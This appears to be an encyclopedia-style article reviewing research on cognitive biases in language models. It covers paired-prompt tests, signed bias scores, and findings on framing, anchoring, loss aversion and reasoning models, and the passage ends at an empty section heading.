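# Reversed and exaggerated human cognitive biases in language models

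## What does it mean for a language model to reverse a human bias?

A cognitive bias is a systematic error in judgment. Something that should make no difference shifts people's answers in a predictable direction, or their answers depart predictably from a stated rule of good reasoning. For example, patients tend to view an operation more favorably when the doctor quotes its survival rate instead of its death rate, although each figure follows from the other. Psychologists have collected such effects since Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published their first studies in the early 1970s, and one popular chart now lists 188 of them.

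Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn from text that people wrote. Since the early 2020s, researchers have given them tests of cognitive bias that were first used on people. Some models reproduce a human error, and some stop making it once they are capable enough. Others err in the same direction as people but go further. Sometimes a model reverses the bias, so wording that makes people more favourable makes the model less so. Reversals are hard to explain by the simplest account of model behaviour, which is that a system trained on human writing picks up human habits. Other possible explanations are the training that comes afterwards and the way the test question is phrased.

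### The paired experiment

A single answer rarely reveals a bias. A manager who gives 60% of a budget to advertising may have been swayed by something irrelevant, or may believe in advertising. Researchers therefore write two versions of a question that are identical except that the treatment version includes an irrelevant feature and the control version doesn't. If the answers differ systematically, the feature caused the difference.

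Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues (2024), in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs*, built 30,000 such pairs, covering 30 biases in 200 management scenarios. In one pair, the model plays a marketing manager at a telecommunications company who must set a budget for promoting a new service package on social media. It chooses from eleven options, from 0% to 100% in steps of ten. The treatment version adds a question before the choice, asking whether the manager intends to allocate more than 87%. A random generator supplied the 87, so it carries no information about the campaign. People's estimates nevertheless move towards a number they have just considered, an effect psychologists call anchoring.

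Models are convenient subjects for this design because they can answer each version in a fresh conversation, with no memory of the other. A person who has answered one version may recognise the other, so psychologists often give the two versions to separate groups. A model's answers vary from run to run because most systems generate text with some randomness, so researchers usually run each version several times and average the answers.

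### A score with a sign

Kraishan (2026), in *The Long Road to the Same Answer*, turns each pair into one number, the signed bias score:

s = k(μT − μC)/(n − 1)

Here μC is the average option number that the model picks in the control version, μT is the average in the treatment version, and n is the number of options. Dividing by n − 1, the largest shift the scale allows, keeps the score between −1 and +1. The symbol k is +1 if the treatment would move people's answers up the scale and −1 if it would move them down. The score is therefore positive when the model's answers move in the same direction as people's would and negative when they move in the opposite direction.

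In the marketing budget example, the anchor of 87% is high, so people should move up the scale and k is +1. Suppose the model's average answer is option 6 (50% of the budget) in the control version and option 3 (20%) in the treatment version. Then s = (3 − 6)/10 = −0.3. The high anchor lowered the model's answer by three tenths of the scale, whereas it would have raised a person's answer.

Scores from different studies are not always comparable. Kraishan divides the shift between the two answers by the length of the scale, while Malberg and colleagues divide it by the larger answer. Answers of 4 and 2 on a seven-point scale therefore give a score of size 0.33 with the first formula and 0.5 with the second.

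A set of test scenarios, or items, can produce four kinds of result. The figures below are invented, with people averaging +0.15 on the same items.

| Outcome | How the model's answers move | Example score |
|---|---|---|
| Human direction | As people's do, and no further | +0.10 |
| Exaggerated | As people's do, but further | +0.40 |
| Absent | Not reliably either way | +0.01 |
| Reversed | Reliably against the human direction | −0.30 |

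The formula uses only the direction of human behaviour, given by k. This is enough to identify a reversal, but to call a bias exaggerated, researchers also need people's answers to comparable items on a comparable scale, which many studies of models don't collect.

The reversal must also be reliable across items. Kraishan gives each version of an item to a model ten times but counts the item, not the run, as the independent observation. Ten runs of the marketing question show how a model handles that question, but only other items can show whether it handles anchors in general the same way. When every model leans against the human direction but there are too few items to rule out chance, Kraishan labels the result "directional" rather than "reversed".

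*Are AI Decision Models Biased?* (Imperatrice, Kameneva and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment on Jev, a model that returns a choice and a probability for each option instead of written text. Jev chose between a certain outcome and a gamble with the same expected value, worded either as gains or as losses. In the classic human study, the share of people choosing certainty fell from 72% under gains to 22% under losses. Jev's share fell only from 100% to 97%, and on a reworded item it did not fall at all. The loss wording raised the probability Jev gave the gamble by 34 percentage points on the classic item, the same direction as in people, but lowered it by 11 points on the reworded item. Jev's response to this one bias could therefore be classed as in the human direction, absent or reversed, depending on the item and on whether the researchers looked at choices or probabilities.

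### What other scores hide

Many studies report bias as the average size of the shift, without its sign. A score of −0.3 is then indistinguishable from +0.3, so a reversed bias looks like an ordinary human one. It also becomes harder to tell a reversed bias from no bias, because random variation doesn't average out to zero once the signs are removed. Malberg and colleagues included a dummy "model" that picks its options at random. Its signed scores average about zero, but its unsigned average is 0.54, higher than that of any of the 20 real models, whose mean is 0.36.

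A different problem arises when researchers count only the errors that people typically make. Knipper, Knipper and colleagues (2025), in *The Bias is in the Details*, sorted the answers of 45 models into biased, unbiased and unrelated, and scored each model's "resistance" as the share of its answers that were not biased. In one example, a model chooses between a surgeon with an 11% mortality rate and another with an 83% success rate. Choosing the second surgeon counts as bias, because 89% of the first surgeon's patients survive. A model biased against positive wording would choose the first surgeon, and so would a model that ignored the wording and calculated the survival rate. Both answers would count as resistance, even though the wording influenced the first model's choice, in the opposite direction from the human bias.

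Keeping the sign can also hide biases, because opposite shifts cancel in an average. If one model scores +0.3 and another −0.3, the mean is zero even though both are biased. *PowerBench* (Martorell, Brau and colleagues, 2026) measured how often 24 models refuse to help users gain power or take it from others. The language of the request changed refusal rates considerably within individual models, but in different directions for different models, so the effects largely cancelled across the group. The researchers therefore used signed scores to look for a shared direction, and separately compared the unsigned size of each model's bias with the size that chance alone would produce. Using both measures, with noise subtracted from the unsigned one, seems safest.

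### When zero is the right answer

A score of zero is the correct result only if the two versions of the question are equivalent, as they are in the framing test of Malberg and colleagues. One version states a percentage, such as an 80% success rate, and the other states its complement, a 20% failure rate. Both give a decision-maker the same information, so a shift in the model's answer in either direction is an error.

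Their test for the planning fallacy, the habit of underestimating how long a project will take, works differently. The treatment version adds the percentage by which similar projects overran. Because this information is relevant, a sensible planner should allow more time after reading it, so an unchanged estimate indicates the bias.

Loss aversion, people's tendency to weigh a loss more heavily than a gain of the same size, is the case most likely to mislead. Malberg and colleagues test it with a choice between a sure gain of a and a coin flip that either gains λ times a or loses a, with λ greater than 2. The control and treatment versions present the same two options in opposite orders. A model that firmly chooses the sure gain both times scores +1, which counts as full loss aversion, and one that firmly chooses the gamble both times scores −1. A model would score zero only if it had no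 preference between the options or chose by their position regardless of content, and nobody would call either behavior ideal.

The ideal choice depends on the standard used. The usual standard is expected value, the average result if one could repeat the choice many times. The gamble's expected value is a(λ − 1)/2, which exceeds the sure gain a only when λ is greater than 3. With a sure gain of $100 and λ = 4, the gamble wins $400 or loses $100 and averages $150, so a model that maximises expected value takes it every time and scores −1. That score indicates a complete reversal of a human bias, but the model has made no mistake by the standard of expected value. With λ = 2.5 the gamble averages only $75, and the same standard favours the sure gain, although Malberg and colleagues describe the gamble as the more profitable option in expectation throughout. Other standards are also defensible,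 since someone who cannot afford to lose $100 has good reason to refuse even the gamble with λ = 4.

"Reversed" describes the direction of a movement. Whether the movement is also an error depends on the standard, and researchers use different ones. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CogBias*, define a model's bias as a systematic, reproducible deviation from a computable correct answer, though they too insist on comparing each question with a control version. Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi (2024), in *(Ir)rationality and cognitive biases in large language models*, use the rules of logic and probability as their standard. In opinion surveys there is no correct answer, only a known human tendency to respond differently when the wording changes. Imperatrice and colleagues decline to compute a single total across tests like these because it would mix incompatible standards.

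### How a language model is made

Developers train a language model in stages. The first and largest is pretraining, in which a neural network learns from an enormous body of text to predict each next word from the words before it. *Language models and psychological sciences* describes the result as a statistical model of the relationships between words and phrases in that text. This base model can continue a passage convincingly but does not reliably do what a user asks. Instruction tuning trains it on examples of requests paired with good responses. Preference tuning then adjusts it towards answers that human or AI raters prefer, often through reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards the model for responses the raters would score highly. Many recent models also go through reasoning training, in which they learn to write out intermediate thinking before they answer. Developers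 increasingly seek improvements in ability from the stages after pretraining, according to *AI Safety Report 2026*, a heise online news article on the international report of that name.

Human biases could enter at almost any of these points, through the original text, the example responses or the raters' preferences. Later training could also remove a bias or replace it with the opposite one. Outsiders have trouble telling which has happened because they can usually test only the finished model. In *Language Models Embody and Amplify Human Cognitive Distortions*, Marin-Llobet, Lehr and Banaji (2026) ask developers to give researchers saved copies of models from successive stages of training, so that they can separate the contribution of each stage. They write mainly about social prejudice and argue that models typically amplify the biases of the people who wrote their training data, but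 the saved copies would be just as useful for explaining a reversal.

### From GPT-3 to large test batteries

*Using cognitive psychology to understand GPT-3* (Binz and Schulz, 2022; published in PNAS in 2023) did most to establish this line of research. Binz and Schulz gave classic psychology experiments to GPT-3, a model OpenAI released in 2020. Twelve of the tests were vignettes, short written scenarios that end with a question. In the best known, a woman named Linda is outspoken, bright and politically active, and the model has to choose whether she is more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller who is also an active feminist. The second description cannot be more probable, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. GPT-3 chose it anyway, as most people do. It answered six of the twelve vignettes correctly and made the typical human mistake on the other six.

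Binz and Schulz were wary of treating this as a close match to human thinking, because the vignettes are famous and they or similar ones were probably in GPT-3's training text. Small changes to a problem could also make GPT-3 fail. It solved a logic puzzle about which of four cards to turn over when the cards appeared in their usual order, but not when they were reordered. They then gave GPT-3 more than 13,000 computer-generated choices between gambles and looked for six biases that Kahneman and Tversky had documented in people. GPT-3 showed three of them.

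Later work found more partial matches of this kind. *Cognitive Effects in Large Language Models* (2023) reports that GPT-3 reproduced several human effects, mostly in how people process numbers, but showed no anchoring. In *Do LLMs exhibit human-like response biases?* (2023), Tjuatja, Chen and colleagues studied opinion surveys, where reordering the options or rephrasing a question is known to shift people's answers. They tested nine models on 2,578 pairs of questions and tracked the direction of the shifts. Some of the significant shifts ran opposite to the human ones, an early report of reversal. The models also reacted to misspellings that don't change people's answers, so some of the apparent bias may have been general sensitivity to the text of the prompt.

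Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi classified answers as correct or incorrect and as human-like or not. Across seven models and twelve tasks, most of the incorrect answers were not the ones people give. This is limited evidence of reversal, because an answer can differ from a person's without showing the opposite bias. Many of these answers contained faulty arithmetic or logic and had no consistent direction. To establish a reversal, researchers need paired versions of each item, enough items, and a score that shows the direction of the bias. Kraishan combined all three by running 30 vignettes from the benchmark of Malberg and colleagues on seven newer models.

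## Which classic decision biases run backwards?

Kraishan tested six classic biases on seven recent models and found that only the framing effect was reliably reversed. Loss aversion, confirmation bias and escalation of commitment were also reversed in every model, but too unevenly across items to rule out chance. Anchoring went in the human direction, and the availability heuristic had no reliable effect. Malberg and colleagues, who built the test items, had found all six biases in the human direction on average. Kraishan's newer models might explain the difference, but the two studies also subtract the answers in opposite orders, which alone could make human-like answers look reversed. Malberg and colleagues also found reversals in two biases that Kraishan left out, the disposition effect and status quo bias, using far more items than Kraishan did.

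### The six biases

Kraishan took five items per bias from the benchmark, each with a different business scenario, and fixed the list of 30 before testing any model. The anchoring items resemble the marketing budget example, where a random percentage comes before the question and people's estimates move towards it.

The framing effect is a change in judgment caused by describing the same facts in positive or negative terms. For instance, shoppers rate minced beef more highly when it is labelled "75% lean" than "25% fat". In the benchmark's framing items, the model rates something on a seven-point scale. The control version uses the favourable percentage, and the treatment version uses the corresponding unfavourable one. Psychologists also use "framing" for people's greater willingness to gamble when outcomes are described as losses, as in the Jev experiment. Kraishan introduces his result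 with this second effect, but his items don't test it.

Loss aversion, the extra weight people give to losses, may lead someone to refuse a coin flip that wins $150 or loses $100. The benchmark's items are the choices described earlier, between a sure gain and a coin flip.

Escalation of commitment means persisting with a failing course of action, especially one's own. A manager who approved a product that isn't selling may fund it for longer than a successor would. In the test, the model is given a past decision and evidence that it was wrong, then indicates how inclined it is to change course. The control version attributes the decision to the model, and the treatment version attributes it to someone else. People are expected to be more willing to overturn someone else's decision, so a negative score means the model is more inclined to abandon its own.

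Confirmation bias is the tendency to discount information that contradicts what one already believes. An investor who has just bought a company's shares, for example, may dismiss bad news about it. In the benchmark, the model reads arguments against a proposal it has made and judges how many are relevant. It has already decided on the proposal in the treatment version, but not in the control version. Confirmation bias should lead people to count fewer arguments as relevant once they have decided. A negative score means that the model counts more after deciding, which could mean it gives opposing views too much weight.

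People who use the availability heuristic judge how likely something is by how easily examples come to mind. After news of a plane crash, many overestimate the danger of flying. In the benchmark, models estimate the probability of an outcome, and the treatment version adds a recent example of it. Kraishan assumes that both versions of every item contain the same relevant information. That is doubtful here because a recent example provides some evidence, so a small rise in the estimate isn't clearly an error.

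### The scores

Kraishan tested seven models from four families, counting Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 with and without extended thinking as two. The others were OpenAI's GPT-5.1, DeepSeek's R1 and V3, and the thinking and standard versions of Alibaba's Qwen3. He ran each version ten times and repeated the runs with different limits on thinking, for a total of 12,350 calls. The table shows his average signed scores beside the averages Malberg and colleagues published for 20 models from 2024.

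| Bias | Seven newer models | 95% interval | Kraishan's label | 20 models from 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anchoring | +0.163 | +0.111 to +0.215 | Human direction | +0.39 |
| Framing | −0.336 | −0.403 to −0.245 | Reversed | +0.41 |
| Loss aversion | −0.586 | −0.914 to +0.031 | Directional | +0.33 |
| Confirmation | −0.139 | −0.249 to −0.043 | Directional | +0.15 |
| Escalation | −0.070 | −0.119 to −0.031 | Directional | +0.07 |
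| Availability | −0.035 | −0.068 to +0.005 | Absent | +0.11 |

On an eleven-point scale from 0% to 100%, a score of 0.1 is a shift of ten percentage points. The anchors therefore moved the newer models' answers by about 16 percentage points on average, while changing who had made a failing decision moved them by seven.

Kraishan's labels depend on a test across the five items for each bias, corrected for testing six biases at once. After the correction, framing (p = .010) and anchoring (p = .037) are significant, but escalation (p = .197), confirmation bias (p = .227) and loss aversion (p = .256) are not. The intervals for escalation and confirmation bias exclude zero, but Kraishan computed them by resampling the items, which tends to understate uncertainty with only five. All seven models lean the same way on the three directional biases, whereas availability is negative in six models and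 slightly positive in the seventh.

### A framing item, worked through

Suppose a purchasing manager rates a supplier from 1 (very poor) to 7 (very good). In the control version, the manager reads that 80% of deliveries arrive on time, and in the treatment version, that 20% arrive late. People should rate the supplier lower in the treatment version, so k, which gives the human direction, is −1. A model that answers 5 in the control version and 3 in the treatment version shifts its rating in the same direction as people, and its score is −1 × (3 − 5)/6 = +0.33.

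Kraishan's average score of −0.336 corresponds to a gap of about two points on a seven-point scale in favor of the negative description, as if the model rated the supplier 3 for being on time 80% of the time and 5 for being late 20% of the time. People rate the negative description lower, and a model that ignored the wording would rate both the same. Kraishan suggests that later training may have overcorrected the human bias, but he presents this as an interpretation that his data can't confirm.

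The scoring formula offers a duller explanation. Malberg and colleagues subtract the treatment answer from the control answer:

m = k(a<sub>C</sub> − a<sub>T</sub>)/max(a<sub>C</sub>, a<sub>T</sub>)

With this order of subtraction, k must be +1 for the human pattern in the supplier example to score positive. The answers 5 and 3 then give (5 − 3)/5 = +0.40. Kraishan subtracts the control answer from the treatment answer, but he describes k as the benchmark's direction parameter. If he used the benchmark's +1 unchanged, the same human-like answers would score (3 − 5)/6 = −0.33. These scores are very close to the published framing averages of +0.41 and −0.336.

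Kraishan writes that he applied k "as specified" so that positive scores always mean the human direction. But he also reversed the subtraction, so this works only if he reversed k too or if the benchmark's data files define k differently from its published formula. He doesn't give k for any item. If he used the published k unchanged, every bias that the benchmark scores with this formula would have the wrong sign, and framing, loss aversion, confirmation bias, escalation and availability would all actually lean in the human direction.

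Anchoring scores could still be positive despite the error. The benchmark's full formula can measure how far each answer lies from a reference point, which for anchoring would naturally be the anchor. With k at +1, the score is then positive when the treatment answer is closer to the anchor than the control answer is. Kraishan's formula has no reference point. If an anchor of 87% raises a model's answer from 50% (option 6) to 70% (option 8), his formula gives (8 − 6)/10 = +0.2 with the same k. One mistake could therefore produce his whole pattern, with anchoring positive on items where the anchor is high and everything else negative.

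This is an inference from the two formulas, and Kraishan may have adjusted k without saying so. The reversals are unconfirmed until someone checks whether the models rated the negative descriptions higher or lower, which anyone can do with the items, scored answers and code he has released.

### Would an expected-value maximiser get the same loss-aversion score?

Loss aversion has the most negative score, but the meaning of that score is uncertain even if the sign is right. Answers are on a seven-point scale, where 1 means a strong preference for option A and 7 a strong preference for option B. A model that always gives the gamble the strongest preference answers 7 when the gamble is option B and 1 when it is option A. Its score is (1 − 7)/6 = −1, the lowest possible.

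A model that maximises expected value behaves this way only when the prize is more than three times the sure gain. With a smaller prize, it takes the sure gain both times and scores +1. The benchmark requires only that the prize be more than twice the sure gain, so such a model could average anywhere from −1 to +1 over five items, depending on the prizes.

Kraishan reports that how far the models lean varies across the five items. He doesn't list the item scores, but his summary figures fit four items near −0.9 and one near +0.65. These average −0.59, and resampling them gives an interval from about −0.90 to +0.03, which nearly matches the one in the table. An expected-value maximiser would produce a similar pattern if the prize was more than three times the sure gain on four items and less than three times on the fifth. This supports Kraishan's suggestion that models trained to give rational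 answers may have learned to maximise expected value.

If the signs are wrong, however, the models took the sure gain on four items and the gamble on one. Maximizing expected value would also lead to those choices if four of the five prizes were small. Looking up the prizes would show whether either version of the explanation holds. A preference for the sure gain wouldn't establish loss aversion either, because some people dislike uncertainty enough to avoid gambles in which they can't lose anything. Separating loss aversion from a dislike of uncertainty would take a second set of items in which the worse outcome of the coin flip is a small gain.

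### Seven models that agree

Kraishan argues that the choice of items alone wouldn't give all seven models the same sign on four biases. If each model's sign were an independent coin toss, all seven would have a 1 in 64 chance of agreeing on any one bias. But the models aren't independent. Two are the same Claude model with thinking switched on and off, and all seven learned from large, probably overlapping collections of text.

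More importantly, all seven models answered the same five items for each bias. If one scenario makes the negative description sound reassuring, it can mislead every model. The agreement is good evidence that the models respond alike to these items, but it doesn't show much about how they would respond to the benchmark's other items. A scoring mistake would also affect every model equally.

If the average and spread of the escalation scores had stayed the same, about eight items would have been enough for significance, even after the correction. The benchmark has 1,000 tests for each bias, and Malberg and colleagues spent only $793.55 on model calls for their entire project.

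### Why the two studies disagree

Kraishan lists three possible reasons why his results differ from those of Malberg and colleagues. He averaged ten answers to each version, whereas they took one, using a setting that minimises randomness. He used five items per bias instead of 1,000, and his models were newer. The studies also differ in smaller ways. Malberg and colleagues reversed the order of the answer options in a random half of their tests. They also let each model reason freely before a separate call extracted its choice, whereas Kraishan required a fixed answer format.

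Repeated sampling makes an average more precise but is unlikely to turn a large positive shift into a large negative one. Dividing by the length of the scale instead of by the larger answer changes the size of a score but not its sign, since both divisors are positive. The choice of items could matter for loss aversion, where scores vary widely, but it is a weaker explanation for framing. All 20 of the original models scored positive on framing, from +0.10 to +0.55, so five items would have to be very unusual to reverse the result.

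The remaining explanations are the newer models and the order of subtraction. In the original study, Claude 3 Haiku scored +0.44 on framing, GPT-4o +0.48 and Qwen2.5 72B +0.37. If Kraishan's signs are correct, later models from the same three developers all reversed the bias, and by a similar amount. This is possible, since AI companies copy each other's training methods. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) used the same benchmark on versions of the open model OLMo that the researchers had fine-tuned on two different sets of instructions. The average framing scores were +0.52 and +0.47, again in the human direction. For framing, the order of subtraction is the simpler explanation, because it accounts for both the sign and the size of Kraishan's result without assuming any change in the models.

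Knipper and colleagues don't settle whether the classic biases reverse in language models, because their resistance score doesn't distinguish a reversed bias from an absent one. The models they tested gave answers consistent with a human bias in 17.8% to 57.3% of cases. Kraishan notes that two reasoning models resisted framing better than the rest, which he considers compatible with a reversal.

### Two reversals in the original results

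Malberg and colleagues found strong reversals in two biases that Kraishan didn't include. One is the disposition effect, investors' tendency to sell assets that have risen in value and keep those that have fallen. In the test, the model owns one asset that has recently gained between 10% and 50% and another that has lost a percentage in the same range, and it must choose which to sell. A second version of the test swaps the winner and the loser, so that a preference for one particular asset cancels out. All 20 models scored negative, with an average of −0.69, which means they preferred to sell the loser.

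Status quo bias is a preference for keeping things as they are. The test labels one of two options as the status quo and then moves the label to the other option. The average score was −0.42, and 18 of the 20 models favoured whichever option would bring a change.

These scores come from the benchmark's own formula and from 1,000 tests per bias, so neither the small sample nor the order of subtraction in Kraishan's study affects them. The reason they are negative is less clear. Malberg and colleagues describe both as a preference for change. That fits the status quo test, though the scenario may also hint that a manager who has an alternative should take it. It fits the disposition test less well, because selling either asset changes the portfolio. The models may have learned the advice to cut one's losses, which is common in writing about investment. Selling the losing asset isn't always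 a mistake, since in many countries it reduces an investor's tax bill.

The disposition result doesn't carry over reliably to OLMo. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* reports scores of +0.26, −0.03 and −0.08 for three copies fine-tuned on one set of instructions, and −0.30, −0.21 and +0.06 for three copies fine-tuned on the other. The sign changed between copies that had the same training data, so a reversal in one model is weak evidence of a reversal in another, even when the test has many items.

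### Sunk costs and dice

Escalation of commitment is closely related to the sunk-cost fallacy, the tendency to continue with a project because of what one has already spent on it. Imperatrice and colleagues tested this on Jev, the model that returns a choice and probabilities instead of text. They used a classic investment problem and a reworded version of it, each with and without earlier spending. Jev refused to invest in all 2,000 answers, so its choices showed no bias. But the probability it gave to investing was higher when there had been earlier spending. It rose from 1% to between 6% and 7% in the classic problem, depending on the order of the options, and from zero to just over 9% in the reworded one.

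These are small shifts in the human direction, whereas Kraishan's escalation score is small and negative. The two results could both be right, because Imperatrice and colleagues varied how much money had already gone into the project, while Kraishan varied who made the original decision. A model could be slightly swayed by past spending and still be more likely to abandon its own decisions than other people's.

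Other work on sunk costs is mixed. Imperatrice and colleagues cite a 2025 study by He and Liu that found little sensitivity to sunk costs, and experiments by Chen and colleagues (2026) in which the strength and direction of the effect varied between models and conditions.

Anchoring looks more secure. Malberg and colleagues, Kraishan, and Imperatrice and colleagues all found it in the human direction, using three different scoring methods. Imperatrice and colleagues told Jev the sum of two dice, then asked it to sentence a shoplifter to between three and nine months. In an earlier experiment with legal professionals, average sentences rose from 5.28 months after a total of 3 to 7.81 months after a total of 9. Jev's rose from 6.25 to 6.55 months, about an eighth as much. Its sentences fell slightly as the total went from 2 to 4, but generally rose from 5 upwards.

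### Does more thinking reduce the bias?

Kraishan mainly wanted to find out whether reasoning models, which write out intermediate thinking before they answer, are less biased. Many psychologists attribute biases such as anchoring to fast, intuitive judgment, which slower deliberation can override. If a model's written thinking works like human deliberation, more of it should bring the answers to the two versions closer together.

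He compared each reasoning model with a counterpart that answers directly. For Claude and GPT-5.1, the counterpart was the same model with thinking switched off. DeepSeek-R1 and the thinking version of Qwen3 can't turn their thinking off, so he compared them with DeepSeek-V3 and the standard Qwen3. Those two comparisons are weaker because the models differ in more than the amount of thinking.

No reasoning model was less biased than its non-reasoning counterpart. Kraishan compared the absolute values of the scores, so the doubt about k doesn't affect this result. GPT-5.1 averaged 0.299 with thinking and 0.243 without, and the other three pairs differed in the same direction by smaller amounts. Across all four families, the reasoning models were more biased by 0.031, with an interval from −0.010 to +0.074 (p = .157). The data don't show that thinking makes bias worse, but the interval makes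 a substantial improvement unlikely on these 30 items.

Kraishan also set limits of 1,024, 4,096 and 8,192 thinking tokens (tokens are the word fragments that models read and write) and recorded how many each call used. The limits often had little effect, so recording only the limits would have suggested differences in thinking that mostly didn't occur. Claude's average rose from 437 tokens to 620 as the limit increased. GPT-5.1 used 116 to 118 at every setting, because the service that passed on the requests converted the limit into a general level of effort. DeepSeek-R1 exceeded the lowest limit in 79% of calls, and Qwen3 in 52%.

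Kraishan therefore compared bias with the number of tokens the models actually used. The size of the bias did not reliably fall with more thinking in any model. It stayed flat in Claude, the only model whose thinking the limits controlled. It rose slightly in GPT-5.1, but mostly between no thinking and about 117 tokens of it. Both models' signed scores became more negative with more thinking. Kraishan describes this as a drift away from the human direction, but if his signs are wrong, it was a drift towards it. The evidence only goes up to about 3,400 tokens, which is short for a reasoning model working on a hard problem.

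In a final test, Kraishan told the models to restate every number in the prompt before answering the anchoring items. Anchoring fell on all five items, but only by an average of about 1.5 percentage points on a shift of 16 (p = .057). It fell in five of the seven models and rose in DeepSeek-V3. Kraishan notes that extra thinking, by contrast, did not reduce anchoring, and he recommends the instruction as a simple measure worth testing. He didn't try an unrelated instruction of similar length, so any extra step before the answer might have had the same effect.

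## Do biases fade, grow or flip as models become more capable?

The trend varies by task. When a question has a provably correct answer, larger and newer models usually make the mistake people make less often, though very weak models also avoid it because they don't understand the question. When a question asks what someone would prefer, the more capable models from 2023 and 2024 answered more like people. In a number-guessing game, models went from less strategic than people to more strategic as newer ones were released. Most of these results come from models that developers have since replaced, and few of the tests could have detected a reversal.

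### From confusion to human error to correct answers

*Human-like intuitive behavior and reasoning biases emerged in large language models* (Hagendorff, Fabi and Kosinski, 2023) compared ten OpenAI models, from GPT-1 to GPT-4, with 455 people on 150 short problems that have a tempting wrong answer. In one, a colony of bats doubles in size every day and fills a cave after 60 days. When was the cave half full? The answer is after 59 days, because the colony doubles on the last day, but many people halve 60 and answer 30. The researchers wrote new versions of famous problems so that the models couldn't simply recall the originals.

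The earliest and smallest models gave the tempting answer less than 5% of the time, but most of their answers made no sense (GPT-1 answered one problem with "a lot"), so the low rate wasn't a sign of good judgment. A mid-sized version of GPT-3 gave the tempting answer 21% of the time. The largest versions exaggerated the human error, giving the tempting answer 70% to 90% of the time, compared with 55% for people. With ChatGPT, the rate fell to 15% for GPT-3.5 and zero for GPT-4. GPT-4 solved 96% of the problems, compared with 38% for people.

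ChatGPT did better than the older models partly because it usually wrote out its steps, while they replied with a phrase. But when Hagendorff and colleagues told ChatGPT to answer as briefly as possible, GPT-3.5 did no worse and GPT-4's accuracy fell only from 95% to 88%. Familiarity with this kind of puzzle may explain the rest of the improvement. Seven solved examples raised a large GPT-3 model's accuracy on the doubling problems from 12% to 92%, without the model writing out any steps.

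The same sequence appeared in 50 questions that needed no arithmetic but contained a false assumption, such as how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark (it was Noah). The large GPT-3 model missed the false assumption 72% of the time, even though it stated the relevant fact correctly when asked separately. It answered 18% of the questions correctly, compared with 74% for GPT-3.5 and 88% for GPT-4.

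Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi found a less clear pattern in chatbots from 2023, which mostly made different mistakes from the ones people make. They gave each model each of twelve tasks ten times. One task was the Monty Hall problem, in which a contestant picks one of three doors, only one of which has a prize behind it. The host, who knows where the prize is, opens a different door with no prize and offers the contestant a chance to switch. Switching wins two times out of three, because the first choice is wrong that often. Most people think the two closed doors are equally likely to have the prize and see no reason to switch.

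GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Claude 2 and Google's Bard recommended switching every time. The smallest version of Meta's Llama 2 did so in eight of ten answers, but only two of the ten contained either sound reasoning or the usual human mistake. It had probably learned the famous answer without the argument for it. *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* (2026) notes that more recent models do better on typical cognitive tests, and some of that improvement could also come from learning answers without the reasoning behind them.

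Across all twelve tasks, 22% of GPT-3.5's answers were human-like mistakes and 44% were other mistakes. For GPT-4, the figures were 4% and 15%. Both kinds of error became rarer, but one can fall while the other rises. When Hagendorff and colleagues told the large GPT-3 model to use algebra, its tempting wrong answers fell from 80% to 29%, while its other wrong answers rose from 15% to 43%. Writing out a calculation helps a model avoid the tempting answer but gives it more chances to make other mistakes. A drop in human-like errors is therefore an improvement only if correct answers replace them.

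### Beliefs improve while preferences become more human

*Behavioral Economics of AI* (Bini, Cong and colleagues, 2026), a working paper from the US National Bureau of Economic Research, separates questions about beliefs from questions about preferences. Belief questions are about what is true or likely. For example, after a fair coin lands heads five times, someone may expect tails next, but the probability is still one half. Preference questions are about what a person would choose. No single choice is right for everyone, but economists usually require a rational person's choices to be consistent with one another.

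One of their preference questions comes from Kahneman and Tversky. In one scenario, a person receives $1,000 and chooses between another $500 for certain and a coin flip for another $1,000 or nothing. In another, the person receives $2,000 and chooses between losing $500 for certain and a coin flip to lose $1,000 or nothing. In both scenarios, the certain option leaves the person $1,500 richer, and the coin flip leaves them either $1,000 or $2,000 richer. Yet most people take the certain option in the first scenario and the coin flip in the second.

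GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro made the same switch in all 100 runs. Llama 3 70B never switched, taking the certain option both times. The table shows how many questions each of these models answered mostly as humans do and how many it answered mostly rationally.

| Model | Human-like on preferences (of 6) | Rational on beliefs (of 10) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 3 | 8 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 4 | 8 |
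| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 5 | 10 |
| Llama 3 70B | 3 | 5 |

Among models from the same company, newer and larger ones tended to give more human-like answers about preferences and more rational answers about beliefs. Claude 2 gave human-like answers to one preference question out of six, the small Claude 3 Haiku to three, and the large Claude 3 Opus to four. On beliefs, Gemini 1.0 Pro answered two questions out of ten correctly, the small Gemini 1.5 Flash five, and Gemini 1.5 Pro all ten. Across the four companies, the newer large models were 27 percentage points more likely than their predecessors to give a human-like answer about preferences, and 41 points more likely to give a rational answer about beliefs. Comparing large models with small ones of the same generation gives similar results, except that the 21-point rise in human-like answers about preferences could be due to chance.

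In a forecasting test by Bini and colleagues, the improvement in beliefs did not extend to predictions further ahead. Models saw charts of a random series in which each value partly carries over into the next, and had to predict later values. People overestimate how much carries over, and so did the small models. The large models were about right when predicting one step ahead, but made the human error when predicting five steps ahead.

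These models date from 2022 to 2024, and companies have replaced them several times since. The preference result also comes from only six questions, all based on well-known research. Textbooks usually explain the correct answer to a famous belief question, but for a famous preference question they often report what most people chose. A model that learned these discussions well would become more rational about beliefs and more human-like about preferences. Bini and colleagues suspect that training on human feedback caused the change in preferences, but they did not test this.

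Bini and colleagues' classification could also hide reversals, because it puts answers that are neither rational nor human-like into a third category, "other". In the example above, this category would include both a model that reversed the human pattern, by taking the coin flip first and the certain loss second, and a model that took the coin flip both times, which is at least consistent. Kahneman and Tversky found that most people prefer a one-in-a-thousand chance of winning 5,000 to a certain 5, but prefer a certain loss of 5 to a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing 5,000. All of the answers from Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro to Bini and colleagues' version of this question were "other", so both models may have reversed the bias, or they may have gambled every time.

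### Model size and prompt detail

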